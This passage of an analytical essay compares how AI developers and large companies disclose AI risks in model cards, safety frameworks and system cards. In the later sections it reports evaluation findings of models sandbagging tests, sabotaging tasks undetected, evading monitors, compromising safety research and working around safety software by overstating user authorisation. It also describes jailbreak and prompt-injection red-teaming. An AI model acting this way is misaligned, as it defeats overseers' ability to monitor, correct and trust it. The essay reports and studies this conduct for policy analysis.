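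The mix of hazards changed too. The share of mentions concerning discrimination and toxic content more than doubled, overtaking technical failures as the most common category. Malicious use rose fourfold, though only to 4 per cent, and privacy and security rose sixfold, to 3 per cent. False information fell to about a third of its earlier share. Social, economic and environmental harm did not change significantly. Developers were paying more attention to misuse, the largest gap in their coverage, and had already been neglecting diffuse harms in 2022. It is unclear whether the overall skew grew or shrank, because Rao and colleagues compared only the later cards with recorded incidents.

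The release reports cover a longer period. The table gives yearly averages on the 0 to 3 scale, calculated from Reuel and colleagues' published quarterly scores and weighted by the number of models in each quarter.

| Subject | 2022 (17 models) | 2023 (38) | 2024 (74) | January to September 2025 (47) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sensitive content | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
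| Unequal performance | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Environmental costs | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Financial costs | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Labour | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Environmental reporting fell sharply, from the most detailed subject in 2022 to one of the least detailed by 2025. Reuel and colleagues also describe a decline in reporting on bias, but the quarterly average for bias is erratic. It fell to 0.23 in the third quarter of 2024 and was 1.09 a year later, higher than in any quarter since early 2023. That last quarter included only 11 models, so two or three thorough reports would be enough to move the average.

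Changes in who releases models could account for some of the fall in environmental reporting, because universities and non-profit groups report more on the subject than companies do. Reuel and colleagues therefore also tracked individual developers across releases. Meta published detailed bias evaluations for its OPT model and the first two versions of Llama, but only vague mentions of bias for its most recent release. They saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Some of the missing results are published later, and about 13 per cent of developers' own evaluations in the dataset appeared after launch. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing it, by which time many people had already chosen to use it.

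Bias takes up a growing share of the risks mentioned in model cards, while release reports discuss it in less detail than before. Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. Rao and colleagues measured each hazard's share of all the risks mentioned by anyone on Hugging Face, while Reuel and colleagues measured how much detail prominent developers gave. If a company cut its discussion of bias by half and its discussion of everything else by three quarters, bias would take up a larger share of a much less detailed report.

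The environmental figures are stronger evidence against the criticism in its usual form. Energy use is a diffuse hazard, since its effects on the climate come from many data centres and fall on everyone. Developers can also measure it and partly control it, and several were reporting it in detail in 2022. If developers simply favoured hazards that they can measure and control, we would expect them to have kept reporting energy use in detail.

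### What insiders said about the gaps

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in autumn 2025 to find out why developers report so little. Five worked for companies, two for non-profits, two for universities and one for a civil society group, so not all of their answers are first-hand accounts of a developer's decisions.

Several people described a lack of good methods. A company employee said that sensitive content gets more attention because people know how to measure it, while other social effects are "fairly nebulous". Another said that new ways of evaluating these effects take a very long time to design. A university researcher said there were no evaluations for bias because bias depends so much on context. Such evaluations do exist, since the dataset contains 465 third-party entries on bias, but the researcher may have meant that none of them is very good.

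Others described incentives. One company employee said bias was "not a priority right now" and that the political climate made it "something we downplay". The employee also said evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business figures or satisfy a regulator. Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and thought companies left the topic out to avoid looking bad. The university researcher suggested that companies care about toxic content because an offensive answer can damage their reputation, a danger their risk managers already recognise.

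The remark about the environment fits the figures better than a lack of methods does, because developers already had methods in 2022. But it is one person's view of why companies other than their own disclosed less. Reuel and colleagues found interviewees through their own contacts and further recommendations. Their interview guide also told interviewers to show the charts of the trends before asking what had caused them, which invites people to offer an explanation even if they don't know the real one. The interviews make it plausible that commercial and political pressure affected what developers published, but they don't show how much of the decline it caused.

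### What very large companies acknowledge

Most organisations that use AI do not publish model cards, but large companies publish annual reports, sustainability reports and statements of principle. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri and colleagues examined 539 such documents from 200 companies: the 100 largest in the world by market value and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They checked which of the 24 risks in the MIT list each company acknowledged. A language model sorted the passages, and a human reviewer made the final decision for every company and risk.

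Thirty-two of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62 per cent of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none (95 per cent confidence interval: 54 to 70).

| Risk | Companies among the 100 largest that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35 |
| Fraud and scams | 29 |
| Loss of privacy | 26 |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25 |
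| Environmental harm | 16 |
| Toxic content | 9 |
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 4 |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3 |
| Misaligned AI | 2 |
| Concentration of power | 0 |
| Competitive races that sacrifice safety | 0 |

Almost four times as many companies acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks as acknowledged toxic content, the standard example of a minor, controllable hazard. This counts against the idea that companies favour minor hazards. However, the Delphi panel rated weapons and the concentration of power about equally severe, yet 35 companies acknowledged weapons and none acknowledged the concentration of power. This supports the narrower criticism that companies neglect diffuse hazards.

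The figure for weapons and cyberattacks needs careful interpretation because the MIT list puts malware and nerve gas in the same category. One in five of the large carmakers, oil companies, food producers and similar firms acknowledged this category of risk, but most were probably thinking of hackers. A bank that warns of AI-assisted hacking is describing a familiar business problem. The 35 companies' disclosures therefore show that firms are willing to acknowledge a category that includes catastrophe, but not how many of them had a catastrophe in mind.

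Saeri and colleagues also compared the number of companies acknowledging each risk with the Delphi panel's view of how likely it was to cause severe or catastrophic harm by 2030. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (the most severe risks get the fewest acknowledgements) to 1 (they get the most), with 0 meaning no relationship. The result was −0.16, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.54 to 0.28. This wide interval, based on only 23 risks, is compatible with a strong preference for minor hazards, no preference, or a slight tendency to acknowledge severe risks more often. It does rule out a close match between the risks companies acknowledge and those the panel considered most likely to cause severe harm.

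There is no obvious reason to expect a close match, because the panel judged the danger to the world, and a supermarket, for example, has little to say about misaligned AI. Companies seem to write more readily about AI risks to themselves than about those they ought to prevent. The panel had rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5, and every extra point raised the chance that a company acknowledged the risk by 7.4 percentage points. Saeri and colleagues found no apparent relationship between who was responsible for dealing with a risk and whether companies acknowledged it. Even in sectors rated extremely vulnerable to a risk, companies left it out 77 per cent of the time.

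Annual reports to investors show the same tendency. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues (2025) studied Form 10-K, the annual report that US-listed companies file for investors. Saeri and colleagues report that the study found companies increasingly disclosing AI risks, mainly legal and competitive ones. That focus fits a document written for shareholders, which may also explain why Allmendinger and colleagues found few mentions of social harms in such filings. The increase in disclosure does not show whether companies' accounts of harm to other people have become more or less balanced.

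All these studies of companies count one sentence about a risk the same as a whole chapter, so a company that gave misaligned AI a single line and discrimination forty pages would appear to treat them equally. The counts can show which risks companies leave out, but they are a poor measure of how companies divide their attention among the rest. They also don't show whether companies favour risks they can control. Saeri and colleagues tried to match each safeguard a company described to the risk it was meant to reduce, but gave up because companies so rarely stated the link. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described at least one safeguard and 68 acknowledged a risk.

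Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that build general-purpose AI models, 11 (85 per cent) acknowledged discrimination and two (15 per cent) acknowledged misaligned AI. The contrast matters to the critics' argument because these companies are among the few that could do something about misalignment. The 15 per cent figure fairly describes what large listed companies tell the public about themselves as companies, but it is a poor guide to what the leading developers publish about their most capable models. The 13 include Apple, Samsung and China Mobile but not OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek, which were not listed on a stock exchange when Saeri and colleagues drew their sample. The study also excluded model cards and other documents about individual models, so a company that discussed misalignment only in a system card would count as not having acknowledged it.

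## Safety frameworks, which put catastrophe first

The leading developers write about catastrophe at length in their safety frameworks and accompanying risk reports. Anthropic limits its policy to the most severe harms that AI could do, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has nearly 60 pages, before the appendix, on misaligned AI in high-stakes settings alone. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Neither definition covers a hazard as minor as an offensive chatbot answer, so the claim that developers favour minor hazards fails for these documents, though developers may still favour some serious hazards over others.

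### The dangers each company tracks

Frameworks change often, so any comparison has to specify the versions. Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 in July 2026. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 dates from April 2026 and was still the newest in late September (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). OpenAI's main document is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In May 2026 it added a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The entries for Meta and xAI describe their 2025 frameworks, plus one change at Meta reported in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which was published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks.

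| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes, two thresholds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Not in the main policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that automates AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in 2025 | Not in 2025 |
| Misaligned AI or loss of control | Yes | Yes, mainly in the 2026 document | Yes | Yes, by July 2026 | Yes |
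| Harmful manipulation | Not in the main policy | Only in the 2026 document | Yes, labelled exploratory | Only large-scale fraud | Not in 2025 |
| Concentration of power | In part | No | No | Not in 2025 | Not in 2025 |
| Job losses, harm from many AI agents interacting, erosion of public knowledge | No | No | No | Not in 2025 | Not in 2025 |

All five companies track weapons, but none lists concentration of power as a separate danger. The public reports of the 100 largest companies have the same gap.

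Anthropic comes closest to an exception. Its threshold for automated research covers AI that could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Anthropic recommends that a developer reaching this threshold be able to show that even malicious insiders could not use its models to cause a catastrophe, with controls that also apply to its chief executive. This would help against a sudden abuse of power by a few people inside an AI company, but would do little to stop a company from slowly becoming too rich and too useful for any government to regulate. Anthropic also makes this recommendation for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following such recommendations alone.

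Some of the gaps in the table are less serious than they look, because a hazard missing from a company's framework may appear in another of its documents, though usually with no threshold that obliges the company to act. Anthropic's main policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, even though its Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. But the company covers cyberattacks in a separate framework that it wrote to comply with Californian law, and it reports tests for harmful manipulation in its system cards. Google leaves less severe risks to its AI Principles.

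### Hazards that moved in and out

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and models that act autonomously. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presents the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". The company said it would instead deal with persuasion through its published rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

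The revision also introduced five tests, all of which a danger must pass to be included. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI did not explain which tests the excluded dangers failed, according to Stelling and colleagues. Persuasion could hardly have failed for lack of any measurement, because OpenAI had already rated GPT-4o and o1 as medium risks for it. It seems more likely to have failed the last test, because propaganda usually works slowly and people can change their minds again.

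Five months later Google DeepMind did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its framework. The threshold is a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", causing harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind said the addition built on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people. The two companies had similar products and access to the same published evidence, so their opposite decisions must have depended largely on what each thought a framework was for.

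OpenAI then brought manipulation back in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which it wrote to meet legal requirements and which also covers loss of control. The company did not announce a change of mind about persuasion, and the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. OpenAI most likely included manipulation because regulators asked about it.

Google has also changed how it treats misalignment. In version 3.0 it called its misalignment thresholds exploratory and declined to set criteria for how much risk it would accept. Version 3.1 merged misalignment with the automation of AI research and added a lower "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness, the skills a model would need to evade oversight. Google has one other tracked level, for weapons, and Rijo reports that it uses both for harm that is significant but not severe. Google has therefore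 extended its framework to smaller harms, but only to smaller versions of the catastrophes it already covered.

### Twelve frameworks scored on 65 criteria

Listing a danger commits a company to very little. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, examined what 12 companies had promised to do about the dangers they listed. They scored each company from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria were grouped into four areas of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. They gave firm promises higher scores than phrases such as "may consider".

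| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
| Amazon | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The scores are low partly because the standard is high. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational and point out that aviation had decades to develop its practices. A company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would score only 54 per cent. The scores also measure what companies wrote, so a careless company with a detailed document scores higher than a careful one with a vague document. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

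The scores for finding unknown risks are the most relevant to diffuse hazards. Nine of the 12 companies scored zero for commitments to look for risks outside their existing categories, and none scored above 10 per cent. OpenAI had done better in its first framework, where it set up a workstream to add new categories and admitted that its list was almost certainly incomplete. Without such a process, a company will tend to keep tracking the risks its staff thought of first. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10 per cent for explaining why they had left risks out.

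Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Meta did best, with 22 per cent, because it described the outcomes it wanted to prevent. But no company combined the severity of an outcome with a probability. OpenAI, for example, counts thousands of deaths as severe harm, but its framework does not specify what probability of causing them would stop a release.

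Among measures for reducing risk, those against loss of control scored lowest, with a median of 6 per cent. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Anthropic promised to develop "an affirmative case" for safety without saying how, and Google said it was actively researching approaches. Stelling and colleagues accept that the lack of detail may reflect honest uncertainty, since nobody has a proven method. Even so, the frameworks are least specific about one of the dangers that would be hardest to reverse.

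All five companies in the earlier table have since changed their frameworks or added to them. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2, from May 2025, and Google's is for version 3.0. OpenAI has kept the same main framework but has since added a governance framework. The Future of Life Institute found that all five companies had fuller frameworks by July 2026, though some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides. Its panel of seven experts graded the frameworks from B− for Anthropic to D for xAI.

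Some revisions weakened the promises. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause on its own if it could not make its models safe enough. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) judged it better to be honest about such constraints than to keep a promise that the company would not follow in practice. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

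Some risk thresholds have become vaguer and others more precise. Version 2.0 of Google's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of AI progress "substantially accelerating". Version 3.0 replaced this with a vaguer comparison to "historical rates", which version 3.1 keeps. Anthropic now uses a doubling of the rate of progress as one of its two tests for the same danger, so outsiders could at least dispute whether the rate had doubled.

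### Which dangers get a threshold

Developers could be leaving out diffuse hazards because nobody can define a threshold for them. Some of their explanations support this. OpenAI includes a danger only if it is measurable. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but for now Anthropic tests only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess. Cohere said it left out AI that acts or replicates on its own because studies of such risks were still immature.

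But developers also track dangers they can barely measure. All five companies now cover misalignment or loss of control in some form, although a model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested, and the safeguards scored 6 per cent. So a company can include a danger in its framework without a good test or a proven safeguard if it considers the danger serious enough.

Job losses are the opposite case, a danger that developers leave out even though they could set a workable threshold for it. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Google has a threshold for a model that could do the work of any of its teams of AI researchers at about the same cost. Both companies have therefore defined the point at which AI can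 replace a group of skilled workers, and they could define it the same way for accountants or call-centre staff.

Developers have no cheap way to stop their models from replacing accountants. A developer can block requests for help with nerve agents and lose almost no customers, but to protect accountants' jobs it would have to stop selling one of the things customers most want. Whether a company can control a hazard at a price it will pay therefore explains the contents of the frameworks better than whether it can measure the hazard. This explanation also fits misalignment, because companies have commercial as well as safety reasons to prevent their models from ignoring instructions.

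This explanation has limits. Frameworks leave out harm from many interacting agents for a simpler reason, which is that each framework assesses one company's models, and many agents can cause harm together even if no single model crosses a threshold. The requirement that harm be immediate or irreversible also excludes most slow harms by definition. A permanent concentration of power would meet that requirement because it would be irreversible, but it would probably fail OpenAI's requirement that a danger be measurable.

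The *International AI Safety Report* is a useful comparison because its writers have no model to sell. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which they had covered in 2025. They explained that uncertainty was greatest at the frontier and that a United Nations panel would consider the broader concerns. A focus on frontier dangers therefore does not prove a commercial motive. However, they kept chapters on labour markets and on risks to human autonomy, and no developer in the table has a threshold for jobs. The comparison is imperfect because a report for policymakers can describe a problem that its writers cannot solve, while a framework is supposed to tell a company's staff what to do.

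### The charge that developers dwell on catastrophe

Other critics have long made the reverse complaint, that talk of catastrophe distracts from harm that AI is already doing. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The AI researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored real ones, such as the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power.

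Critics who say that disclosures favour "minor, controllable" hazards also say that two of those four examples, labour and the concentration of power, are missing. The two groups largely agree about what developers leave out, though they disagree about whether catastrophe deserves the space it gets.

Recent events lend the complaint some support. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of lawsuits alleging that chatbots made by OpenAI, Google and others encouraged self-harm in users who later died by suicide. It also criticises companies for reversing earlier bans on military use. Suicides don't fit the thresholds in the frameworks, because each is a separate death with its own causes. xAI's 2025 framework set a limit of 100 deaths, but it covered only deaths from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure, so 100 separate suicides would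 not count towards it.

The focus on catastrophe doesn't necessarily mean that work on present harms has suffered. The institute's panel gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind B−, C and C for their handling of current harms, but D+, D+ and D for existential safety, meaning their plans for keeping control of highly advanced AI. If the companies were neglecting present harms to focus on future ones, we might expect the reverse. But the two sets of grades rest on different standards, and controlling a superhuman system is much harder than watermarking images. The comparison also can't show what the companies would have done about current harms if they hadn't worried about catastrophe.

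Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of the complaint in three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

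This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about one danger makes people worry less about another. It is weaker evidence about organisations, which often have fixed resources. A safety team that spends a month on tests for biological weapons cannot spend the same month on suicidal users, and a parliament has a limited number of days for AI bills. The participants also saw headlines rather than safety frameworks, so a legislator who assumes a company's list of dangers is complete could still be misled.

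A second form of the charge is about motive. In 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI research team Google Brain, argued that large companies were spreading fear of human extinction to win regulation that would hurt their open-source competitors. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. His example shows that some warnings come from people without a commercial interest, but it doesn't establish the companies' motives.

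The documents give mixed evidence. Anthropic argues in its policy that outside bodies should judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers, but asks them to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, which is some evidence against the view that it is trying to crush small competitors. On the other hand, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought a draft bill from Anthropic, leaked that year, would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Mowshowitz takes AI risk seriously and considers even Anthropic's safety culture inadequate. In November 2026, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed further legislation. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December.

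A company can lobby for rules that suit it and still be right about the danger. Ng's argument is therefore a reason to check the evidence for catastrophic risk more carefully, and to look closely at who would bear the cost of any proposed rule, but not a reason to think the risk is small.

### Executives' warnings and their companies' policies

During 2026 the heads of AI companies began to warn about catastrophe in stronger terms than their frameworks would suggest. That November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on developers holding it back at signs of trouble, whether by choice or because they have to. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had meanwhile paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep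 up. Nine months earlier the company had deleted its promise to pause unilaterally, so an outsider could hardly have predicted the decision from its policy.

Anthropic's written policy may yet cover the speed of research. In October the company published a roadmap that treats this as a separate problem from the release of dangerous models, and it plans to produce a policy framework on it by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

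OpenAI's framework had more visible consequences, though an important part of it was unfinished. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the 2025 revision did not yet specify how the company would respond to a model at the highest level, "Critical". In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach that level for cyberattacks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, in response to this evidence and a security incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold and tightened security around the rest. The company also announced that it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework". On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had crossed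 the threshold, the first to do so.

The episode suggests that frameworks are more than publicity, because a threshold written in advance contributed to an expensive delay. But OpenAI worked out many of the safeguards only when a model was about to need them. Several of the larger promises executives made in 2026 are even vaguer. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind said they supported the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-funded competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. None of them defined what would trigger or end a pause.

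Google DeepMind's public statements and formal policy also differ on diffuse hazards. In September 2026 its co-founder Shane Legg warned that AI capabilities must not get ahead of safety, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a *Financial Times* article. Legg was speaking as the company launched an institute to study what advanced AI will do to education, society and human wellbeing. One of the institute's first three essays was about economic policy. The company is evidently willing to publish work on such effects, but its safety framework sets no threshold for any of them that would oblige it to respond.

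## System cards, red-team reports and what outsiders later found

Unlike safety frameworks, system cards cover offensive answers as well as biological weapons, so they are useful for seeing how developers divide their attention between minor and major hazards.

### Anthropic's pages, counted by hazard

Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a detailed contents list, so anyone can count the pages it gives to each hazard. The table covers the 152 pages between the introduction and the chapter on capabilities. It counts each page under the hazard named in its heading, or under the new heading if one begins on that page.

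| Hazard in the heading | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI, including dishonesty and factual errors | 52 | 34% |
| Welfare of the model itself | 27 | 18% |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 16 | 11% |
| Cyberattacks | 14 | 9% |
| Automated AI research | 9 | 6% |
| Prompt injection (planted instructions that hijack a model) | 9 | 6% |
| Harmful requests in general | 5 | 3% |
| Malicious use of agents, including influence campaigns | 4 | 3% |
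| Suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | 4 | 3% |
| Political bias and elections | 4 | 3% |
| Social bias | 3 | 2% |
| Child safety | 2 | 1% |
| How Anthropic assesses risk | 3 | 2% |

Misaligned AI, weapons, cyberattacks and automated research take up 91 pages of this card, or 60 per cent. The chapter on everyday safeguards, which covers topics from harmful requests to social bias, has 18 pages. Weapons and harmful requests can both be tested, but weapons, the far more severe hazard, get about three times the space. This card therefore contradicts the claim that developers favour minor hazards.

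The narrower criticism about diffuse hazards is much better supported. The card has no heading for concentration of power, jobs, inequality or energy use. The closest topics it covers are influence campaigns and election integrity, which together take up four pages.

The 27 pages on model welfare fit neither version of the criticism. Anthropic interviewed the model about its circumstances and tracked its apparent distress during training. The concern the model raised most often was that training might have shaped its answers, which would make them poor evidence. Anthropic therefore spent more pages on a hazard that nobody knows how to measure than on weapons. However, it can run such interviews easily and in large numbers, and it has no comparable way to study the labour market.

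Tests that are easy to run can also inflate a page count. An automated audit of the model's behaviour fills 18 pages of the alignment chapter, partly because software can produce so many results. Some of the most worrying findings can be reported in a sentence. Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If it is, the other results in the alignment chapter deserve less confidence.

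The length of a chapter does not track the size of the danger either. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) located the biological and chemical tests for the earlier Claude 4 Opus on pages 88 to 103 of its card. Those tests also take up 16 pages, although the models had changed a good deal in between. The institute found no such tests for the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model.

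Anthropic seems to have kept the same system card layout for its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card in order, and the chapters on cyberattacks, everyday safeguards, agents and alignment have the same numbers as in September.

### How OpenAI and Google arrange theirs

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the seven points the company considers most important to know about the launch. Three concern misaligned AI. The others concern cyberattacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), safe behaviour in browsers and workplaces, and harmful requests, including those from users under 18. None of the seven concerns biological weapons or any diffuse hazard.

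Four of the points report improvements on an earlier model, and another announces wider monitoring. The remaining two contain bad news. Astra was rated Critical for cyberattacks, and it was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI probably would not have put this on the first page if it wanted only to reassure readers.

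Further down, OpenAI reports tests of one diffuse hazard, emotional reliance among teenagers. Its researchers took difficult conversations from real use and checked whether the model's replies followed age-specific rules. Astra did better than the previous model, but OpenAI warns that such scores do not estimate how often a problem occurs in typical use. The card presents the hazard in a form that a developer can test one conversation at a time, and such tests cannot show how many teenagers come to depend on a chatbot over a year.

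Google DeepMind's model cards provide "essential information" on limitations, mitigations and safety performance, according to its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). The cards summarise the results of the company's frontier tests, and separate safety reports give them in full. Anyone who counted pages only in the cards would therefore underestimate how much the company writes about catastrophe. In the safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind describes its estimates of harm from weapons as highly uncertain, because there is so little historical data, but still uses them to decide which scenarios deserve attention.

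Some gaps in cards come from haste. In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later it had still published no card. If the tests took place, Google knew the results and may simply have chosen to prioritise the launch over the write-up.

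OpenAI published Astra's system card on time but then had to correct it. Six days after release, it revised the alignment section to explain which tests it had built after training, added a warning that the absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable across settings, and removed a confusing chart. Two weeks later it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the test wrongly. OpenAI logged all these changes publicly, but people who read the card in its first week saw fewer of the limits.

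### What red teams look for

Red-team results depend heavily on what the testers are told to do. For one set of jailbreak tests, OpenAI told attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, to get forbidden help from GPT models on biology, violence and cybersecurity. It then measured how often Astra refused. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, to check that Astra had not merely learned to resist the attackers used in training.

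In a harder version, the attacker could read each answer and change its approach. OpenAI allowed it several attempts and counted the model as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. This rule makes a large difference to the result. If the attempts are independent, a model that resists each one 99 per cent of the time has about a 37 per cent chance of resisting 100 in a row (0.99 to the power of 100).

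OpenAI tested the model without the filters it has in ordinary use, so the results probably overstate the danger to the public from jailbreaks. The brief also left out any harm that does not require an unsafe answer. For example, a model could help millions of students with their essays and gradually make them worse at writing, yet pass the test perfectly because every answer was harmless.

This approach works well for prompt injection, a hazard that a developer can control. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker and reports that resistance to planted instructions rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent. The failure rate therefore fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level. OpenAI also dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models had nearly reached the maximum score. A developer can report this kind of progress with every release, but nothing comparable exists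 for inequality.

For the 5.2 card, Anthropic gave people up to 16 hours to work with Mythos on scientific tasks about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements, apparently as safe stand-ins for weapons work. Thirteen of the 16 people on the bacteriophage task and 14 of the 16 on the rare-earth task said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but a poor judge of which ideas were new.

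Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the threshold for novel weapons, but reasonably asked what score would have shown that it had. If Anthropic had set a figure beforehand, such as an average of 5 out of 10 for feasibility, readers could check the decision against the result instead of having to trust the company's reading of mixed evidence. The exercise also could not show whether anyone would succeed in a laboratory, because the graders assessed written reports.

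### Bad results beneath a reassuring summary

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, examines how well a card's summary matches its contents. It compares the June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers did not test the models.

In the June card, Anthropic reported that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning to work against attempts to test and evaluate its behaviour. Anthropic also reported that the model had become worse at resisting prompt injection and at handling conversations about self-harm. Simula's researchers judged that Anthropic had disclosed these results quietly, beneath a reassuring headline, and considered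 this the clearest sign that it had presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

Anthropic knew about the results and had time to publish them, so how prominently they appeared was a choice. But that choice covered two small or moderate hazards as well as a possible sign of a catastrophic one. It is therefore evidence that Anthropic played down bad news in general, and gives little support to the idea that the company plays down large hazards in particular.

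Three months later, Anthropic reported several setbacks in the summary of the 5.1 card. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and it was less honest under pressure. The company also reported that the model had worked around safety software in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored exchanges, sometimes by overstating what a user had authorised.

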